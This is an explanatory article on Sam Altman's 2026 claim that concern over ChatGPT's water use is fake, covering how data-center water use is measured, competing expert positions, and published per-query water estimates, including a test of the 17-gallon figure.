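# Sam Altman's February 2026 dismissal of ChatGPT water-use claims, and what data centers actually use

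## What Altman said and how water use is measured

Data centers are buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for users elsewhere. The computers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, which many data centers have traditionally removed by evaporating water. Many of the power plants that supply them also use water. As artificial intelligence (AI) has boomed, this water use has become publicly disputed. In *Estimating data center water use* (2026), Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, counted around 8,000 English-language news stories on data centers and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

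In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that the water issue was "totally fake". His short answer combined several claims that each need different evidence.

### The interview of 20 February 2026

While in India for the India AI Impact Summit, Altman gave a live interview at the Leela Palace hotel to Anant Goenka, executive director of the Indian Express newspaper group. The interview was an Express Adda, an event hosted by The Indian Express. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* gives the date as Friday, 20 February. Business Today (2026) says he spoke on Saturday, but Chitkara University (2026), the event's academic partner, had already posted its account of the evening on Friday.

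The Indian Express posted a clip of the exchange and released the whole conversation, first on video and then as a 50-minute audio episode, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026). TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'* gives the time of the water passage as about 27 minutes into the video. In the fullest transcript, printed by Business Today, Altman begins: "Water is totally fake; it used to be true." He explains that data centers used to rely on evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate into the outside air, "but now that we don't do that". He then turns to internet warnings against using ChatGPT because each query supposedly takes 17 gallons of water. He calls this "completely untrue" and "totally insane", and says it has no basis in reality. A query is one message to a chatbot and the answer it produces.

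The published transcripts have nearly the same wording but place a full stop differently. Business Today and eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* end the sentence after "we don't do that", which leaves a clause unfinished, as often happens in speech. TechRadar starts a new sentence with "Now that we don't do that" and continues it into the warnings on the internet. That version is more grammatical, but its meaning is odder, because it implies that the warnings appeared once the practice they complain about had ended. With either punctuation, Altman says without qualification that evaporative cooling has stopped.

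Fortune (2026), which quoted from the clip, softened Altman's statement in paraphrase, writing that the data centers behind ChatGPT have "largely" moved away from evaporative cooling. The transcripts contain no such qualifier. Altman's "we" could mean OpenAI and the companies that run its computers, or the data center industry as a whole, and checking the statement requires different evidence in each case. Fortune's paraphrase adopts the first reading.

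Press accounts have also been unclear about what Altman called fake. TechRadar's summary applied "totally fake" to claims about ChatGPT's water use. In Business Today's transcript, he applied the phrase to the water issue as a whole, and "completely untrue" and "totally insane" to the 17-gallon figure. The difference matters because an extreme number from social media is easy to refute, and refuting it doesn't settle his broader claim about water.

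Three claims come out of the passage:

1. A query does not use 17 gallons of water (about 64 liters) or anything like it.
2. Data centers used to rely on evaporative cooling and no longer do.
3. Water is therefore not a real concern.

The claim about gallons concerns only the amount per query, so it could be right even if every data center in the world evaporated water all year round. The claim about cooling could also be right while power plants still use water to supply the data centers with electricity. Together, the two claims are not enough to support the conclusion about water in general. A very small amount per query may or may not add up to a large total over a very large number of queries, and a total that looks modest for a country may strain one town's water supply in a hot week.

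When Altman said "It used to be true," he probably meant that water was a fair objection to data centers while they cooled by evaporation. He can hardly have meant that a query once used 17 gallons, although the remark reads that way alongside that figure.

Altman called concern about AI's energy consumption "fair" when it is about total use rather than use per query. He has not changed his position on water. In early September 2026, he said on the "Sources" podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman on concerns over AI water use*, 2026). According to the Free Press Journal, he also compared the routine water use of a very large modern data center, such as for sinks and toilets, to that of an ordinary office building.

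### Withdrawal and consumption

Whether such statements hold up depends partly on what "using" water means. Hydrologists and engineers distinguish withdrawal from consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the public supply, whether or not it later goes back. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates.

Withdrawal and consumption can differ greatly. A power plant on a river may withdraw an enormous volume of water, run it once through its cooling system and return nearly all of it a little warmer, so it consumes little. A few data centers cool themselves this way with seawater. A cooling tower, which sprays warm water into a stream of air, withdraws much less but evaporates a large share of it. Operators also have to drain some of the remaining water regularly, because minerals build up in it as the rest evaporates. The drained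 water counts toward withdrawal but not consumption.

Masanet uses more detailed terms, which help in reading company figures. He reserves "withdrawal" for water taken directly from nature and calls the water that enters a facility its "input". The two are equal for a data center with its own well, but a municipal utility has to withdraw more than its customer receives because water mains leak. Water that leaves the facility, to a sewer or back to its source, is "discharge", and consumption is input minus discharge. A water meter at the gate therefore measures input, which can differ from both withdrawal and consumption.

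Consumption and withdrawal are both legitimate measures. Consumption shows how much water a river basin loses. Withdrawal is closer to what a water utility has to worry about, since pipes, pumps and treatment works must deliver the full amount even if much of it returns through the sewer an hour later. Masanet assessed 31 studies of data center water use and found that many were inconsistent in their terminology. When a study uses vague words such as "use" and "demand" without specifying consumption or withdrawal, readers can't check whether its calculation counted the same thing throughout.

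Comparisons between data centers and homes can also mislead when they mix withdrawal with consumption. Households return most of the water they use indoors to the sewer, so they consume less than they withdraw. Comparing a data center's consumption with homes' withdrawal makes the data center look smaller than a like-for-like comparison would, while comparing its withdrawal with homes' consumption makes it look larger.

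### Direct and indirect use

Direct water use is the water used at the data center itself. At sites that cool by evaporation, most of it goes to cooling. The rest goes to humidifying the air around the computers, which prevents static discharge, and to kitchens, toilets and cleaning. Masanet expects the staff to need about as much water as a similar number of people in an office building. Altman's comparison with an office building, which restates his second February claim, therefore describes a data center that uses almost no water for cooling.

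Indirect water use is the water used to generate a data center's electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants boil water to drive turbines and usually need additional water to cool the steam. Reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation, and solar panels need occasional washing. Some estimates also include earlier steps, such as processing fuel or manufacturing the panels. Embodied water, a third category that most estimates leave out, is the water used to make the data center's chips and other equipment.

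Direct and indirect water use often occur in different places. A data center may be in one river basin and the power plants that supply it in several others, so a company can reduce its demand on the local town's water supply and still increase water use elsewhere. An estimate that covers only direct use will normally be lower than one that covers both, but that does not make it wrong if it states its scope clearly.

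### Calculating water use from electricity

Many operators do not publish how much water individual sites use, so researchers usually start with estimates of electricity use, which are more common, and convert them to water use with three ratios.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a data center uses on site for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computing equipment consumes. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

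Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers, another 0.2 goes to fans, pumps, refrigeration and losses in the electrical system. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead.

The energy water intensity factor (EWIF) is the number of liters of water it takes to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. It describes the power supply, not the data center, and varies with the type of power plant and how it is cooled.

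Put together, they give the standard formula:

**water = (computing electricity × WUE) + (computing electricity × PUE × EWIF)**

The part before the plus sign is direct water use, and the part after it is indirect use. PUE appears only in the indirect part because power plants generate electricity for the fans and pumps as well as the computers.

As an example with invented round numbers, suppose a data center's computers consume 1,000,000 kilowatt-hours, the site has a WUE of 1 and a PUE of 1.2, and generating its electricity consumes 2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Direct water use is 1,000,000 × 1, or 1 million liters. Indirect use is 1,000,000 × 1.2 × 2, or 2.4 million liters. The total is 3.4 million liters.

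Now suppose the operator switches from evaporative cooling to dry cooling, which blows outside air over sealed pipes or coils and evaporates no water. Direct use drops to practically zero. But dry cooling has historically needed more electricity, so assume the PUE rises to 1.3. Indirect use becomes 2.6 million liters, which is also the new total. The operator has saved 0.8 million liters, not the full million, and most of the original water use remains. Other invented numbers would give different proportions, but ending evaporative cooling would still remove only the direct part of the formula. Altman's concession on total energy use is therefore partly a concession on water, to the extent that the electricity comes from sources that consume water.

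The same arithmetic works for a single query, using that query's electricity instead of the data center's, and for a country. For larger areas, Masanet sums the formula over types of data center and periods of time, because a small server room differs from a very large AI facility and conditions on a January night differ from those on a July afternoon. All the ratios have to fit the same region, period, kind of facility and definition of use.

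This last condition is harder to meet than it looks, especially for EWIF. Masanet cites consumption factors from 0 to less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour for common power plants other than hydroelectric dams, depending on the plant and its cooling. Published factors for dams can be far higher. One for the United States, which assigns all the evaporation from reservoirs to electricity, is 84. Withdrawal factors, again excluding dams, range from 0 to more than 200. Replacing the 2 liters of consumption in the invented example with a withdrawal factor of 100 raises indirect use at the original PUE from 2.4 million to 120 million liters, although nothing at the data center or the power plant has changed. Both results can be correct, but adding the larger one to a direct figure that counts only consumption would give a meaningless total, because it would mix withdrawal with consumption.

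WUE has a similar weakness. When the Green Grid, an industry group, introduced the ratio in 2011, it specified only "annual water usage", which companies could read in more than one way. A later international standard defines two versions, one that counts all water entering the site and another that subtracts water leaving it for certain kinds of reuse. A researcher who treats the first version as consumption will overestimate it wherever a site discharges a lot of water. PUE also comes in several versions, and only the strictest fits the formula exactly. The looser ones count some electrical losses as computing, which lowers the ratio and causes researchers to underestimate indirect water use.

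WUE and PUE figures also have to come from the same kind of cooling system. Combining the low WUE of a dry-cooled site with the low PUE of an evaporatively cooled one would, in many cases, describe a data center that does not exist. Such combinations are becoming more plausible because new AI computers can run on warmer coolant, which outside air can cool efficiently in many climates, but a study still has to justify using them.

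Masanet's calculation for the United States in 2030 shows how much these choices matter. He combined low and high projections of computing electricity, 295 and 612 billion kilowatt-hours, with the lowest and highest national WUE values in the studies he reviewed, 0.22 and 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Direct water consumption ranged from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion liters a year, a more than twentyfold difference. Electricity accounts for a factor of about two, and WUE for a factor of about eleven. The high WUE assumes that most data centers will still cool by evaporation in 2030, and the low one assumes a substantial shift to advanced liquid cooling. Most of the gap therefore depends on how far and how fast data centers move away from evaporative cooling, a change that Altman described as complete.

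## Three positions on AI's water use

Some people agree with Altman, for different reasons, that the alarm over AI's water use is misplaced. Some of his critics think that figures for data centers alone leave out most of the water AI uses, because they exclude power plants and chip factories. Others are less concerned with yearly totals than with how much water a single data center draws from a town's supply during a heat wave. Several people hold more than one of these views, and they agree on the national totals more than their headlines suggest.

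### The alarm is misplaced

Altman argues that a query uses almost no water, that data centers have dropped the cooling method that used it, and that electricity deserves the attention instead. In *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, Fortune's reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted his February call to "move toward nuclear, or wind, or solar" quickly. By September, Altman was saying that concerns over AI's water use don't hold "up to any scrutiny", Becker (2026) reported in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* for the Californian news site CalMatters.

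Andy Masley has made the case at far greater length in *The AI water issue is fake*, which argues that AI is "barely using any water" at the national, local or personal level. WIRED (2025) described him as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort where they do the most good.

Masley's national figures are for the United States in 2023. Data centers of every kind and the power plants that supplied them consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day, about 0.2 percent of the country's consumption. The data centers themselves consumed about 50 million gallons, or 0.04 percent. American golf consumes about thirty times that on-site amount. Masley attributes about a fifth of the data centers' water to AI, on the rough assumption that water use follows electricity use. If data centers' electricity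 use triples by 2030, he expects them to consume 150 million gallons a day on site, about as much as 1 percent of the country's irrigated corn.

He has added a note acknowledging that one of his comparisons fails, because it sets data centers' water consumption against a steel industry figure that he now thinks measures withdrawal. His comparisons with golf and corn do not depend on that figure.

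At the local level, Masley compares the water data centers use with what the community gets in return. He cites an estimate that all the data centers in Arizona would use 905 million gallons in 2025. The golf courses of Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, use 29 billion gallons a year. He calculates that data centers bring the county fifty times as much tax revenue per gallon as golf. He argues that a desert city needs some industry and should prefer the kind that pays the most for the least water. He also expects a big new customer to help a water utility, because most of a utility's costs are fixed and can be spread over more sales. The only place he found where data centers had pushed up water costs was Newton County, Georgia, and he considers the data center one of several causes there.

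For individuals, Masley compares chatbot queries with everything else a person does. An American's daily life consumes about 422 gallons of water, mostly through food, manufactured goods and electricity, which he equates to 800,000 queries. He gave a higher estimate of AI's impact in Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saying that 200 to 1,000 queries would raise a person's emissions and water use by 1 percent. The essay's number implies that it would take 8,000 queries to raise water use that much. If he meant a day's footprint both times, even 200 queries a day is very heavy use. He added that cutting back on queries takes time and effort that people could put into changes that matter more.

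Other writers have come to similar conclusions. Slow Boring's *There's plenty of water for data centers* is subtitled "Probably the last worry you should have about either water or AI". Necefer, who works on the Colorado River, estimates in *Everyone Is Blaming AI for the Water Crisis* that one drive there used more than 20 times as much water as 11 weeks of AI use.

Masley became well known partly for correcting a figure in *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao. The book said that a proposed Google data center near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times the water that the local population consumed. WIRED reported that Hao acknowledged a substantial error and thanked him. By Masley's account, the city had supplied its water use in cubic meters, and the calculation treated the number as liters. The calculation also assumed that the site would draw water at its maximum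 possible rate all year. With both errors corrected, Masley puts the data center at 10 to 20 percent of the city's water use. This refutes the original claim, but it also counts against the view that data centers have little effect on local water use, because a utility would notice a new customer of that size.

Masley concedes more than his title suggests. He limits his argument to the United States, accepts that individual data centers can strain local systems, and writes of "very real problems" with electricity. He also writes that many data centers rely on evaporative cooling, so his argument neither depends on Altman's claim that the practice has ended nor supports it.

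### Power plants and chip factories use water too

An operator that reports only the water entering its own site leaves out indirect use, such as the water consumed in generating its electricity. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research organization, cites studies that put indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption, and says indirect use is "often ignored in water use reporting". The omission matters most after a switch to dry cooling, when the operator reports all the water saved on site but none of the extra water used at the power plant.

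According to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Harvard public health researchers Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici estimate that 472 large American data centers account for about 300 billion liters of water a year, roughly three quarters of it through electricity generation. They treat cooling and power as separate problems because the water comes from different places. Cooling strains local supplies, especially in dry river basins in the western and south-central states, where better cooling systems, recycled water and drought planning would help. Elsewhere, the remedy is electricity that takes less water to generate.

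According to the institute, Guidi and Dominici say that public debate misses the distinction between water used for cooling and water used for power. Cooley and Shimabuku criticize reporting in general. Neither pair of researchers quite claims that companies understate their water use.

There is less evidence on the water used to make chips. Guidi and Dominici count only the water for running data centers. Cooley and Shimabuku name chip manufacture as a form of indirect use but give no separate figure for it. *Sustainability and Computing*, an article in a computer science magazine, lists server manufacturing beside cooling and electricity as one of three parts of AI's water use. Chip factories do use water, but it is much harder to say how much of it to attribute to a given data center than it is for the water used to generate electricity.

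Masley accepts the point about electricity, and his numbers are almost the same as Guidi and Dominici's. Their 300 billion liters a year is about 217 million gallons a day, within his range of 200 to 250 million, and both estimate that a fifth to a quarter of the water is used at the data centers themselves. The match may be partly luck, since they counted only large sites and he counted all of them. The disagreement is about what the number means. Masley replies that nearly everything that runs on electricity, including a digital clock, uses water indirectly, and that power plants rarely use drinking water. Cooley and Shimabuku acknowledge that data centers account for a small share of national and global water use.

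In New Delhi, Altman recommended nuclear, wind and solar power to address AI's energy use. Wind and solar need little water, as Cooley and Shimabuku note, so they would also reduce AI's indirect water use, though nuclear power might not.

### The harm is local and comes on hot days

Shaolei Ren, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside, has studied data centers' water use for more than a decade. People alarmed about AI often cite his work, but he is not clearly one of them. He told science writers in 2025 that the real story is "a lot more nuanced" than the competing claims, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI’s water use*.

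*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren co-wrote, starts from the observation that the United States has no "national reservoir". Data centers mostly buy treated drinking water from local systems. The country has about 50,000 of these systems, most of them small, and they cannot bring in supplies from other states as easily as power companies can. Each must build treatment works, pumps and pipes large enough for the day of highest demand.

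Data centers that evaporate water in hot weather often use six times their daily average on the highest day. Engineers call this ratio the peaking factor, and it is unusually high for a water customer. The highest day also tends to come when other customers need more water. A site that evaporates water for only a few weeks can report a low yearly total and a good WUE while its utility keeps a large capacity in reserve for it. Han and colleagues describe a data center under construction in Indiana whose owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water. The site has still secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather, and may be unable to run at full capacity until that supply is ready in 2031.

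Han and colleagues also disagree with Altman about the move away from evaporative cooling, which he offers as the reason to stop worrying. They describe operators who turn to dry cooling because the local system has no water to spare, and who then draw more electricity on summer afternoons, when the grid is already under strain. Public debate tends to overlook these operators' unmet demand for water. Han and colleagues would rather have utilities and companies plan for peak demand together, with companies paying for new capacity and reporting their highest daily use.

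Han and colleagues concede that yearly totals are "relatively modest", and they take no position for or against any project. They exclude water used by power plants because most of it is not drinkable, which puts them closer to Masley than to the Pacific Institute on this point. Their projection for 2030 is also not far from his: their main scenario has data centers consuming 60 to 110 billion gallons a year, and his 150 million gallons a day comes to about 55 billion a year. The percentages differ greatly because Masley divides by all the fresh water the country consumes, including irrigation, while Han and colleagues divide by what customers of public water systems consume and arrive at 4 to 7 percent.

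Both sides cite data centers in Newton County. Masley points out that Meta's data center there uses about 2 percent of the county's water, less than a planned car factory would. Han and colleagues point to another data center's request for 6 million gallons a day, which could exhaust the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said of the request. Both claims can be true, because an existing customer's share of water use is a poor guide to whether the utility can supply a new one.

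The dispute over peaks also weakens Masley's argument about fixed costs. He has in mind a "large, consistent buyer", but a data center that needs a big pipe mainly in July is large but not consistent. Unless the utility also charges for capacity, it has to spread the cost of that pipe over the relatively few gallons the data center buys. Masley can answer that companies often pay for the pipe themselves, and Han and colleagues report one commitment of up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana. Even with funding, finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

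Residents near data centers make a broader complaint, and water is only part of it. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community, and lists water among their worries along with pollution, utility bills and opaque deals with local officials. In February 2026 the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted down a $1.5 billion project after protests over electricity and water, according to *AI vs Climate* (Gusain, 2026), a report for the Indian news site Firstpost.

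Masley thinks misleading stories have fed much of this anger, but he accepts that construction of a Meta data center in Georgia put sediment into groundwater and left residents' taps dry, and he says they deserve compensation. He attributes the damage to building work in general rather than to AI's water use, since the data center had not yet begun to operate.

### How experts responded to Altman

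Altman's February remark drew a loud response, but little of it came from people who study water. Gusain wrote that some people applauded the remark as an attack on misinformation, while others were outraged because they thought he was trivializing a complex issue. The critic she quoted by name, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, objected instead to Altman's comparison of the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy needed to raise a human being. The industry leaders and sustainability advocates mentioned by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East criticized the same comparison.

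Quiroz-Gutierrez answered the claim about cooling by citing a January 2026 report from the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence. The report found that 56 percent of data centers worldwide still use evaporative cooling in some form. He accepted that OpenAI had moved away from the method, so the figure contradicts Altman only if his "we" meant the whole industry.

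Ren came closest that month to giving a specialist's reply, though he did not mention Altman. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*, a set of slides for Vermont lawmakers, Ren (2026) repeated that the country has no national reservoir. His examples included a data center that had become the largest water user in a city of about 70,000 people, and a planned "zero-water" data center in Wisconsin whose water use on its peak day he estimated at 30 times its average.

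Specialists responded to Altman in September, after he said that 38,000 queries use as much water as one almond. Neither of the two Becker quoted said the number was wrong. Ren said "The information we have is so limited", and listed some of what an outsider would need to know, including the data center's location and cooling system, the length of the prompt and the amount of reasoning it required. Michael Kiparsky, who directs the Wheeler Water Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, said there was "no published data", certainly not for California. The same objection applies to anyone who claims to have refuted the almond figure, but only OpenAI can publish the calculation behind it.

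Altman's other September comparison, between a very large modern data center and an office building, is less accurate. Industry representatives had made similar claims before him, and Cooley and Shimabuku tested them that same month. They compared reported withdrawals for 65 data centers, mostly from Google and Microsoft, with a 2012 federal survey of large commercial buildings. The median data center withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, compared with 18,000 for the average large office building, and 91 percent of the data centers withdrew more than that average. Altman's comparison is therefore wrong for the large data centers now running. The result does not rule it out for particular new sites, because some entries may be whole campuses and the newest designs may use much less water.

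Altman was right to reject the online claim that a ChatGPT query uses gallons of water, and none of these researchers defends it. Cooley and Shimabuku study individual facilities, and Guidi and Dominici study yearly totals. Ren's team did publish a per-query estimate in 2023, which found that about 30 queries to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumed half a liter, including the water used to generate electricity. Seventeen gallons per query is nearly 4,000 times that rate. Danelski, in *The Unquenchable Thirst of AI*, a profile of Ren for his university, adds that newer models are probably more efficient. ISACA's *AI's environmental impact is harder to measure than it looks* traces the popular claim that casual use of ChatGPT takes a bottle of water to the same 2023 research, and Ren has complained that journalists sometimes take the study out of context. Masley says that the researcher behind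 another version of the claim, a whole bottle for each query, has since abandoned it.

### Where the positions part

With the gallons out of the way, five disagreements remain.

1. How much water does one query use? The estimates that Gusain collected run from about a quarter of a milliliter to 39 milliliters, depending on the model and the method. All are small, but the highest is about 150 times the lowest, and the gap becomes important when billions of queries multiply it.
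2. Which water should count? Cooley and Shimabuku want power plants and chip factories in the account. Han and colleagues leave them out when they study public water systems. Masley includes power plants in his totals but sees nothing special about a data center's share.
3. Has evaporative cooling ended? Altman says so without qualification. Masley, who shares his conclusion, does not, and Han and colleagues describe new sites that have reserved water for it.
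4. Do yearly totals matter more, or the hottest days? Masley's comparisons with golf and corn use totals. A utility deciding whether it can connect a new data center needs to know the peak.
5. Who can check? Altman has given figures without publishing the data behind them. By early September 2026 California lawmakers had passed two bills to make data centers' water use more transparent, and technology and business groups opposed both.

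## How much water one ChatGPT query uses

Published estimates of how much water a single chatbot query uses range from about a quarter of a milliliter, or five drops, to just over half a liter. Most of them multiply the electricity one query needs by the liters of water used per kilowatt-hour. Researchers have disagreed about both numbers, but far more about the electricity. Each estimate also applies to a particular model at a particular time, which people usually leave out when they repeat the number.

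### The bottle of water

The comparison to a half-liter bottle of water has been part of the debate since April 2023. In The Markup's *The secret water footprint of AI technology* (2023), Ren estimated that ChatGPT consumed that much water to answer 20 to 50 questions, which works out to 10 to 25 milliliters per answer.

*Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much water a request to GPT-3 consumes. Ren's team chose GPT-3 because Microsoft, whose data centers ran the model, published water usage effectiveness (WUE) and power usage effectiveness (PUE) figures for its locations. The model's developers had estimated that generating 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4 watt-hours per page. The team assigned that 4 watt-hours to a medium-sized request, with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. Using Microsoft's U.S. averages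 and 3.14 liters of water per kilowatt-hour generated, they calculated that a request consumes 2.2 milliliters at the data center and 14.7 at power plants. The total is 16.9 milliliters, so about 30 requests consume a 500-milliliter bottle of water.

The result depends heavily on location. By the same method, the request consumes 7.1 milliliters of water in Ireland and 47.5 in Washington State, where much of the electricity comes from hydroelectric dams. The current version of the paper gives a range of 10 to 50 responses per bottle. The estimate excludes water used to manufacture chips, for which Li and colleagues found no public data. They considered it conservative, partly because an open model about the size of GPT-3 had used 16 watt-hours per request in tests. Google's later measurements suggest that such tests can overstate energy use, because a working chatbot processes many people's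 requests together.

In September 2024 The Washington Post, working with Ren, published a much higher figure for GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reported it as 519 milliliters, about one bottle, for a single 100-word email. The earlier figure was one bottle for 30 requests.

Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, points out that the Post assumed 140 watt-hours per email, 35 times the energy in the GPT-3 estimate. Dividing 519 milliliters by 140 watt-hours gives 3.7 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average in the earlier paper, so almost all of the increase came from the energy figure. That figure is very hard to believe. Masley says the servers running GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied an entire server for 50 seconds. In practice, such a server answers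 many people at once, in a few seconds each.

Masley has also tried to work out where the 140 came from. Ren had said on a podcast that he interpolated from small open models because OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret. Masley thinks Ren took the energy use of Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and multiplied it by 26 because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But the same reports described a design that uses only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which would justify multiplying by four. Masley makes several smaller corrections and concludes that the energy figure was 50 to 250 times too high.

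Ren, however, said in an email quoted in Sentient Media's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use* that the energy estimate came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a public calculator of AI's environmental impact. Both accounts may be true, since EcoLogits also had to infer the energy use of models whose details were secret. Ren called the 2024 estimate "time-specific, assumption-based" and said nobody should use it to describe ChatGPT in general or today's systems.

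According to Sentient Media, EcoLogits now estimates that writing an email with ChatGPT 5.5 uses 6.11 milliliters of water, about one eighty-fifth of the Post's figure. Ren attributes the drop to "methodological changes and newer data sources", though he adds that it is broadly consistent with the efficiency gains Google has reported. Part of the drop therefore comes from correcting a bad estimate rather than from saving water.

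### Figures from AI companies

In his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that "the average query" uses 0.34 watt-hours and "about 0.000085 gallons of water; roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is about 0.32 milliliters of water, less than 1/1,600 of the Post's figure.

Altman did not explain how he calculated either figure. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the disclosure but listed several unanswered questions, including which model Altman meant, what he counted as an average query, whether the energy figure included cooling and storage, and whether the water use was direct or indirect. The energy figure is plausible for its time. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), a review of computing's footprint, gives two outside estimates for a text query, 0.3 and 0.42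 watt-hours. The water figure has no comparable support. Both figures are now eighteen months old and predate GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model.

A month later, the French company Mistral AI instead counted as much as it could. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle study of the company's model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. A 400-token answer (about 300 English words) from its chatbot consumed 45 milliliters of water. That is 140 times Altman's figure, but it includes manufacturing the servers as well as running them.

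Mistral AI calls the study "a first approximation". There is no reliable inventory of what it takes to make AI chips, so the analysts had to estimate the impacts of making them, which account for a significant part of the total. The company did not say how much electricity an answer takes or how the 45 milliliters divide between chip factories, power plants and cooling. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Mistral's model uses much more water in operation than ChatGPT or whether its analysts counted more sources of water use.

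In Google's August 2025 paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues measured the electricity drawn by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot, added shares for idle machines and the building's overhead, and divided by the number of queries. The median text query in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips accounted for 0.14 of that, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and overhead for 0.02 each. To estimate water use, they left out the overhead and multiplied the rest by 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, the average on-site water consumption of Google's data centers, which gave 0.26 milliliters.

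This is the best-documented of the company figures. It covers energy thoroughly but counts only the water consumed at the data center, not at power plants. At the American average in Ren's paper, generating 0.24 watt-hours would consume another 0.75 milliliters, bringing the total to about 1 milliliter.

Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 milliliters as orders of magnitude lower than the 45 from Mistral and the 50 from Ren's team, but both of those higher figures cover more than cooling. For cooling alone, the American average from Ren's team was 2.2 milliliters, about eight times Google's figure. A better model on better hardware could easily account for that difference.

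| Estimate | What it describes | Energy | Water | Water counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3, medium-sized request, US average | 4 Wh | 16.9 mL | Cooling and electricity |
| Washington Post, 2024, as Crouse reported it | GPT-4, 100-word email | 140 Wh | 519 mL | Cooling and electricity |
| Altman, June 2025 | ChatGPT, "average query" | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 mL | Not stated |
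| Mistral AI, July 2025 | Mistral Large 2, 400-token answer | Not stated | 45 mL | Life cycle, including server manufacture |
| Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 | Gemini, median text query | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | Cooling only |
| EcoLogits, 2026, as Sentient Media reported it | ChatGPT 5.5, one email | Not stated | 6.11 mL | Not stated |

The 2026 entry comes from a calculator, not from measurements on OpenAI's machines.

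### Testing the 17 gallons

None of these estimates is close to 17 gallons, and the origin of that figure is unclear. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*, Altman said in September that he had seen a different claim, that each query was like running the shower for six hours. A shower that long would use several hundred gallons, so he may have been exaggerating for effect both times.

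A unit error is one possible explanation for the figure of 17 gallons per query. Half a liter is 17 US fluid ounces, and Neowin's *ChatGPT 'drinks' half a litre of water for every 20 prompts* gave Ren's 2023 estimate as "17 oz" for every 20 to 50 queries. Anyone who wrote "gallons" instead of "ounces" and left out the number of queries would get 17 gallons each. Someone starting from the Post's figure of a bottle per email would only have to get the unit wrong. This is a guess that no source confirms.

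Whatever its origin, the figure of 17 gallons (64 liters) per query is far too high. It is 200,000 times Altman's figure, which is itself disputed, but it is also 124 times the Post's estimate. That estimate is the highest in the table, and the researcher behind it no longer supports applying it to current use.

Electricity use is a better test of the 64-liter figure. In studies of American data centers, published figures for water consumption range from 1.37 to 15.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, counting both cooling and power generation. Even at 15.8, a query would need about 4 kilowatt-hours to consume 64 liters. That is about 12,000 times Altman's energy figure and 29 times the 140 watt-hours that Masley found absurd. A 10-kilowatt server would have to run for 24 minutes to answer one query. At 2.5 billion queries a day, ChatGPT would need roughly 3,700 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly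 as much electricity as the United States uses.

At 17 gallons each, 2.5 billion queries a day would use an equally unbelievable 42.5 billion gallons of water, roughly a third of the fresh water the United States consumes daily, based on Masley's national figures.

If an ordinary text query uses 0.34 watt-hours, the same intensities imply that it consumes between 0.5 and 5.4 milliliters of water, or from about a tenth of a teaspoon to slightly more than one teaspoon. With the American averages that Ren's team used, the estimate is about 1.4 milliliters. Altman's figure of 0.32 milliliters is below this range.

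### The almond

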